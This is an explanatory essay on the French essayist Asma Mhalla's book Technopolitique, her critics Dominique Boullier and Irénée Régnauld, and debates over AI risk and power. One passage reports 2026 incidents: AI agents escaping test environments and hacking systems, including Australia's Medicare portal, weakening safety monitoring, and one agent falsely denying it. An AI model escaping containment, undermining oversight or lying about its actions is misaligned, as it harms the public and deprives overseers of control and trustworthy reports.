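### Whom the story serves, and whether it is true

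Mhalla's suspicion of narratives from Silicon Valley has some basis. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement warning that AI could lead to human extinction. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* reports that the signatories included leaders of the companies building the technology. A chief executive who calls a product dangerous also advertises its power, and may hope for rules that only rich firms can afford to follow.

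But the employee who raised the alarm in September 2026 had resigned, and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Dismissing the danger can also serve a company's interests. Ryan Hogg (2025) reports in *Mistral boss says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI outsmarting humans* that Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, considers the preoccupation with superintelligence "very religious". Mensch sells AI models and would gain from lighter regulation, so if a commercial motive discredits the warnings, it also discredits his reassurance.

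The political effects of a fear do not show whether it is justified. Nuclear missiles were a real threat during the Cold War, and fear of an attack also enriched arms makers and helped governments justify secrecy.

French campaigners who take extinction seriously already accept part of Mhalla's complaint. Pause IA, which wants to halt work on the most advanced systems, publishes a ranking of scientists' estimates of the danger. Yann LeCun, at the low end, considers it less likely than an asteroid strike. Specialists in one forecasting study put the risk of extinction at 3 per cent. But Pause IA's *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques* warns that the people on the list define "doom" differently, sometimes including nuclear war or the collapse of society, and disagree about dates. The percentages are therefore hard to compare, as Mhalla suspects, though the danger could be serious even if all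 of them are unreliable.

Yoshua Bengio argues in *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* that the stakes are high enough to call for a backup plan even if catastrophe is unlikely. Mhalla suspends judgement on the odds, so she cannot assume that they are close to zero. This is a reason for precautions, though she does not draw that conclusion. The International AI Safety Report, which she prefers to the prophets, comes from a group led by Bengio, one of the scientists most worried about extinction.

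This report found no reply to Mhalla by name from Pause IA or the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a Paris non-profit, though one may exist. Her disagreement with these groups is easy to exaggerate, because she has not argued against safeguards and they have not argued that ownership is unimportant.

### Whether the two concerns compete

Mhalla's preference for questions of power would matter most if talk of extinction drew attention away from them. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested for this kind of distraction in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online experiments, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain different kinds of news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments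 did not measure how legislators spend their limited time, where distraction is more plausible.

Several proposals address the concerns together. Bengio's network of non-profit laboratories is meant to defend democracy, guard against rogue AI and avoid concentrating too much economic, political or military power in one place. In 2025 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA helped launch an appeal for international "red lines", with examples ranging from mass surveillance to AI that copies itself without permission. In Belgium, a French-language issue of Gresea's economic journal printed a call to pause superintelligence alongside a social critique of AI.

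The incidents of 2026 make the two even harder to separate. Companies test AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, in environments closed off from outside systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had got out of such environments and hacked other systems, according to a December 2026 Reuters report. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counts 19 cases of misbehaviour that OpenAI had published by mid-October, most from May or June.

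In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of this until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In October ABC News described two other cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so, and OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

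None of this comes close to extinction. But the Safety Report that Mhalla recommends appeared in February, before most of these cases, so its account of what "current" systems could do was already going out of date when she cited it.

Mhalla's questions fit the Australian case well. A private company's agent entered a public system, and a government did not find out for about three months. But ownership does not explain the agent's behavior, and a public laboratory running the same model would face the same technical problem. Campaigners for a pause have the opposite difficulty, because they cannot enforce one unless outsiders have the right to inspect the companies. That right is already in dispute in Europe. The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover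 such tests because of its research exemption.

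## What French critics dispute: the argument, the evidence and her expertise

The two main French attacks on *Technopolitique* came from people who distrust Big Tech as much as Mhalla does. Dominique Boullier, a sociologist at Sciences Po who studies digital platforms, reviewed the book on 17 April 2024 in *AOC*, an online journal of ideas. His title, "Technopolitique ou l'art de la pêche au gros" ("the art of big-game fishing"), is apparently a joke about her fondness for the word "big". Irénée Régnauld, an essayist and co-founder of the technocritical association Le Mouton numérique ("the digital sheep"), followed on 16 May in the online magazine *Le Vent Se Lève*. His title attributes to her a democracy of "us against them", and he used it again the next day on his blog, Mais où va le web.

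Boullier objected to Mhalla's lack of investigation and to her hyperbolic style, which is full of "hyper", "big" and "meta" but has no precise definitions. He also found little substance in her writing on economics, technology and international affairs. Régnauld mainly complained that she is reluctant to name the people, companies and governments responsible, which leaves a vague "us" facing a vague "them".

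### Whose evidence it is

*Technopolitique* is a work of synthesis. Neither Mhalla nor Seuil presents it as based on interviews, archives or fieldwork. She does cite sources, in a dozen pages of notes, but Boullier is right that the book offers no investigation.

That alone does not discredit a political essay. Reporters at Reuters, CNN and *The New York Times* uncovered most of what outsiders know about Starlink in Ukraine, and a theorist can build on their work. Régnauld (2026) does the same in his own book, *La sommation technologique*. He relies on the investigative outlet Disclose for his statement that French police illegally use facial recognition on their phones. His figures for the electricity demand of Europe's data centres, which could rise from about 97 terawatt-hours in 2023 to between 165 and 200 in 2030, come from the Shift Project, a French think tank on energy and climate.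 He cites these sources in footnotes, where readers can check them as they go.

Mhalla relies on borrowed facts, which she has to handle carefully, and she misread the jobs estimate she gave the Assemblée nationale in May 2024. One slip in a hearing does not discredit her book, but it is the kind of mistake people make with figures they have not worked on themselves, which is the main reason Boullier's complaint matters.

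### "Hyper", "big" and "meta"

The table of contents supports the complaint about style. The introduction and first chapter of the Italian edition have headings such as "The risk of a hyperpower", "Technologies of hyper-speed" and "Big Tech are the infrasystem". Another heading there, on the "diffraction of space-time and schizophrenia of the system", borrows terms from both physics and psychiatry.

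Boullier is less fair in saying that Mhalla leaves such words undefined. Her definition of Big States is clear enough for a researcher to sort countries by it, at least roughly. "Hyper-speed" is harder to defend, because she does not say how fast something must be to qualify. When Politique Internationale asked what she meant by a technological shock, she conflated speed with dual use, though a technology can have either without the other. A nuclear reactor, for example, can serve both civilian and military ends without being fast.

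The word "total" is more problematic than "hyper". How much a company controls its users varies, for example between a phone maker and a social network, and the name Total Technology obscures that variation.

Boullier is more cautious with his own terms. His report for Sciences Po, *Puissance des plateformes numériques, territoires et souverainetés* (2022), opens with a chapter of definitions, starting with "le numérique" ("the digital"), which he puts in quotation marks and follows with a question mark.

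The best defence of Mhalla's vocabulary is that an essay for the general public needs names for things that scholars have not yet finished measuring. "Big Tech" was itself journalists' shorthand, modelled on "Big Oil", and it caught on because it was useful. But this defence covers only words that help readers tell one thing from another, as "BigState" does. "Infrasystem" adds little to "infrastructure".

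### Economics and the question of motive

Mhalla does address economics. She includes financial power among the three kinds she attributes to Big Tech, and she described AI's supply chain to the deputies, from chips to data centres. She is weaker on motive. The owners of a technology firm may want control because they have a political project, or because a monopoly earns more than a competitive business. Either motive could lead them to build the same satellites and data centres, so the infrastructure alone does not show which motive they have.

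Some of Musk's decisions look commercial and others political. SpaceX behaved like an ordinary supplier in 2022 when it asked the Pentagon to pay for Starlink in Ukraine. His purchase of Twitter that autumn is harder to explain commercially, since he said publicly that he was overpaying. Mhalla's political explanation fits the Twitter purchase better than the Starlink request, and she would need to classify many more such decisions before extending it to the whole industry.

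Boullier gives money a larger role. In *La domination par l'IA*, Marshall (2026) reviews his book *Déshumanités numériques* (2025), in which he asks what becomes of people's capacity to think, judge, create and act. She names four dominant forces in his account: technical infrastructures, deregulated financial capitalism, the probabilistic models behind AI, and the attention economy, in which companies compete for people's time to sell advertising.

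Mhalla worries about the same capacities when she writes about cognitive war, but the attention economy can harm them without an enemy. A platform funded by advertising will try to keep people scrolling even if nobody wants to change their opinions. If most of the harm comes from that business model, training citizens to resist manipulation addresses the smaller part of the problem, and rules on advertising and product design would do more. Nobody has measured how much of the harm comes from the business model and how much from adversaries, so Mhalla needs to defend her choice to emphasize adversaries.

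Marshall also discusses Boullier's idea of platform "suzerainty", which he contrasts with the rule of law. In feudal Europe, a suzerain was a lord who let vassals govern their own lands in return for loyalty and service. The word suits a government that keeps its laws and elections but runs its services on a foreign company's cloud. Suzerainty implies less than Mhalla's two-headed Leviathan, because a vassal remains separate, has its own interests and can rebel. The term also fits Europe better than the United States, because a suzerain does not take orders from a vassal, and Anthropic obeyed Washington's order in June 2026.

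Boullier's book also became outdated quickly. Marshall notes that large language models had again advanced greatly in the ten months since it appeared.

### "Us" and "them"

Régnauld's objection is wrong as a judgement on Mhalla's work in general. On 15 May 2024, the day before the review came out, she named Altman, Musk, the chipmaker TSMC and two Israeli targeting programs when she spoke to deputies in parliament. Two years earlier she had devoted all of *Musk 3t* to one man, and *Cyberpunk* traces an ideology through Nick Land, Curtis Yarvin and J. D. Vance.

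This criticism is stronger against the broad claims of *Technopolitique*. "Big Tech" covers companies that sell phones, advertising or chips, or run online stores, and they have different customers and different disputes with the US government. If Mhalla writes that Big Tech wants something, readers cannot tell which company she means, so they cannot check the claim against evidence.

The book's subtitle says that technology makes soldiers of "us", a word that also groups together people with very different amounts of power over technology. When a minister buys an AI system for the civil service, the clerks who have to use it usually don't get to choose it. In *La sommation technologique*, Régnauld distinguishes between such groups. He writes about workers in poorer countries who label training data and moderate social networks, about translators, designers and teachers who fear that AI will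 replace them or degrade their work, and about the French ministers who promote AI.

Mhalla still has a reason to write "we", since her idea of sovereignty depends on citizens acting together. But she should explain who among "us" gains from the present arrangement, because those people are unlikely to help change it.

### Régnauld's search for French roots

La Fabrique's page for Régnauld's *La sommation technologique* lists its publication date as 11 September 2026. He does not name Mhalla in the introduction, so his argument there is a rival to hers rather than a second review.

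Régnauld opens with the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, where Vice-President Vance told his hosts that regulation must not hold AI back. A day earlier, Emmanuel Macron had announced €109 billion, mostly private money, for data centres in France. Régnauld then admits that this opening is too convenient. He argues that telling the story as a clash between powers exaggerates their confrontation and hides the fact that both sides want to digitise everything. He adds that denouncing American "colonisation" lets the French believe that the problem comes from elsewhere.

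He therefore draws his evidence from France. He notes that Gabriel Attal, then prime minister, used the word "simplification" 24 times in a 2024 speech about bringing AI into the administration, and he examines investors who back both technology companies and a reactionary social order. In *Un technofascisme à la française*, the presentation of a filmed interview with Régnauld, Cervera-Marzal (2026) places the billionaire Pierre-Édouard Stérin in a "techno-reactionary" bloc, along with promoters of "digital sovereignty". Mhalla has proposed a version of digital sovereignty for France, but the text does not mention her.

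In his review of the book, *Dépasser les binarismes de la tech* (Guillaud, 2026), the technology writer Hubert Guillaud explains that Régnauld sees an "ordinary fascisation of the state" more than a technofascism built into digital tools. The causes he lists are mostly older than AI: a strong central state, an administrative habit of keeping files on people, wider police powers, harsher immigration law and the pursuit of welfare claimants. An interview with him, *La technologie n'est pas intrinsèquement fasciste* (Lefèvre, 2026), takes its title from his view that technology is not inherently fascist.

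Mhalla looks for the political project in the technology and its owners, while Régnauld looks first at what governments and employers were already doing, and then at how technology helps them do more of it. This is the clearest difference between them. He also writes that tech "is not a homogeneous ideological bloc". On his account, a French government could replace every American supplier with a French one and still use the same surveillance.

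Régnauld and Mhalla agree more than their dispute suggests. Both draw on Jeffrey Herf's idea of reactionary modernism, Régnauld in his introduction and Mhalla in her newsletter nine days after his book came out. Régnauld also concedes that most of the AI systems running in French data centres come from the United States. This supports Mhalla's focus on American power, since a French ministry can write its own rules for such a system but does not decide whether an American company keeps supplying it.

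Their remedies overlap as well. Régnauld wants democratic control over how people design technology, with a role for trade unions and local authorities. He also wants a right not to digitise some activities, and social ownership of infrastructure that neither the market nor an authoritarian state should run. Mhalla similarly proposes treating Big Tech as public infrastructure. Régnauld is clearer about who would take part, and his workplace proposal gives employees a say before their employer introduces a system. He calls his answers imperfect and tentative, and like Mhalla, he has difficulty explaining how a state that he considers increasingly authoritarian would agree to any of this.

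Other critics of technology have started to dispute Régnauld's account. He devotes a chapter to the failings of technocritique, including campaigns that demand a halt to AI without challenging the capitalist order that funds it. Allier and Lapière-Bourrély (2026) answer him as historians in *Qu'est-ce que la technocritique ?*, published in the ecological review *Terrestres*. They return to the foundations of the tradition and stress the material side of technology. The argument has also reached a wider public ahead of the 2027 presidential election. Régnauld explains the French camps to voters in *Critiquer le technofascisme et la technocritique avec Irénée Régnauld*, a podcast episode by Mathilde Saliou of the technology news site *Next* (Saliou, 2026).

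### How reviewers received *Cyberpunk*

Press praise for the first book, *Technopolitique*, had already emphasized its density. The Bibliothèques numériques de la Défense quote the daily *La Croix* calling it "teeming with complexity and dizzying".

Mhalla's second book, *Cyberpunk*, drew the same complaint about style. Christian Sautter, a former French finance minister, and Catherine Cadou reviewed it in October 2025 in *Cyberpunk et si beau livre* (Sautter and Cadou, 2025), calling it "annoying but indispensable". They were annoyed that its short, crackling sentences fly off in all directions, like the state as spectacle that Mhalla denounces. They shared part of Boullier's objection, but their review was favourable and they admired her "scathing" talent.

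Erika Pirić, reviewing the book in a Croatian political science journal, points out that Mhalla concentrates on the United States and the English-speaking digital world, the same limit that Régnauld's book implicitly challenges. *Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme* (Durand Folco, 2026), published in the Quebec journal *Possibles*, cites *Cyberpunk* among recent works that have deepened the concept of technofascism in academic debate.

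*Du technofascisme au vectofascisme*, an essay on the website of the artist Grégory Chatonsky, accuses those who use the word "technofascism" of "conceptual laziness", because it describes billionaires backing an authoritarian president without explaining what technology adds. The essay objects to a common label and is not a review of Mhalla's work. She could answer that she tries to supply the explanation, since in *Cyberpunk* she describes platforms and AI systems taking over the work of watching and steering people.

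### Her academic record

Seuil calls Mhalla a doctor of political studies, and she writes on her Substack profile that she holds a PhD in political science. The EHESS has a doctoral field called "political studies", so both phrases may describe the same degree. Neither source gives the university, year or thesis title, which theses.fr, the national register of French doctorates, normally records. Boullier's and Régnauld's objections concern her book, not her degree.

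Her link to the Laboratoire d'anthropologie politique is easier to establish, because the laboratory's website had a page for her by May 2024. She is an associate researcher there, which in France usually means an affiliation with a research team without the permanent salaried post that a CNRS researcher holds. Seuil's publicity for *Technopolitique* shortens this to "researcher", which is accurate but may suggest more than an affiliation.

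*Polytechnique Insights*, the École polytechnique's magazine, says Mhalla teaches at the school, at Sciences Po and at Columbia University's Global Centers. Souveraine Tech introduced her as a *maître de conférences* at Sciences Po. At most French universities this is the title of a tenured lecturer. Sciences Po has also long used it for part-time teachers who lead small classes, so the title alone does not show that she held a permanent post.

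Mhalla's best-known writings are two books from a general publisher, an essay in *Le Grand Continent*, press articles and a newsletter. Her influence does not rest on peer-reviewed research, so specialists first tested her main ideas in reviews, after publication. Neither Seuil's biography of her nor her own lists an article in a peer-reviewed journal. This record is normal for a public essayist but thin for a researcher.

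Formal rank cannot settle the dispute. According to Lefèvre, Régnauld was still a doctoral student at the EHESS in September 2026, so comparing degrees would favour Mhalla over one of her two main critics. Boullier writes in *Critique du numérique, numérisation de la critique* that researchers do not always control the place they occupy or the standing of what they say. That applies to him as well, as he had published his own account of platform power two years before he reviewed Mhalla's.

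Mhalla's radio series, interviews and two parliamentary hearings show that editors and politicians wanted to hear from her, but they are little evidence of whether she is right. Her mistakes matter more because more people hear them. Some of the harshest language in this debate is aimed at other people. When Régnauld writes of "self-proclaimed experts" and researchers turned influencers, he means promoters of technology in France.

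Mhalla has also criticised academia. In June 2023, the business magazine *Décideurs* headlined an interview with her "The system does not value new thinking". In RTL's portrait the following spring, she said she had met sexist attitudes and even racism in her academic work, but not in banking. Her experience may partly explain her distance from universities, but it does not rebut Boullier's and Régnauld's criticisms of the text.

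Mhalla says in the introduction that the book is not "the technical reflection of an expert", which is the closest she comes to an answer. This answers part of Boullier's criticism, since she promises a political vision rather than an investigation. But it makes his other point more serious, because she calls herself a political theorist on Substack, and theorists can rely on other people's facts only if their own concepts are clear. The disclaimer also helps only people who read it. The deputies who questioned her in 2022 and 2024 had invited her as a specialist and had to judge her figures on that basis.
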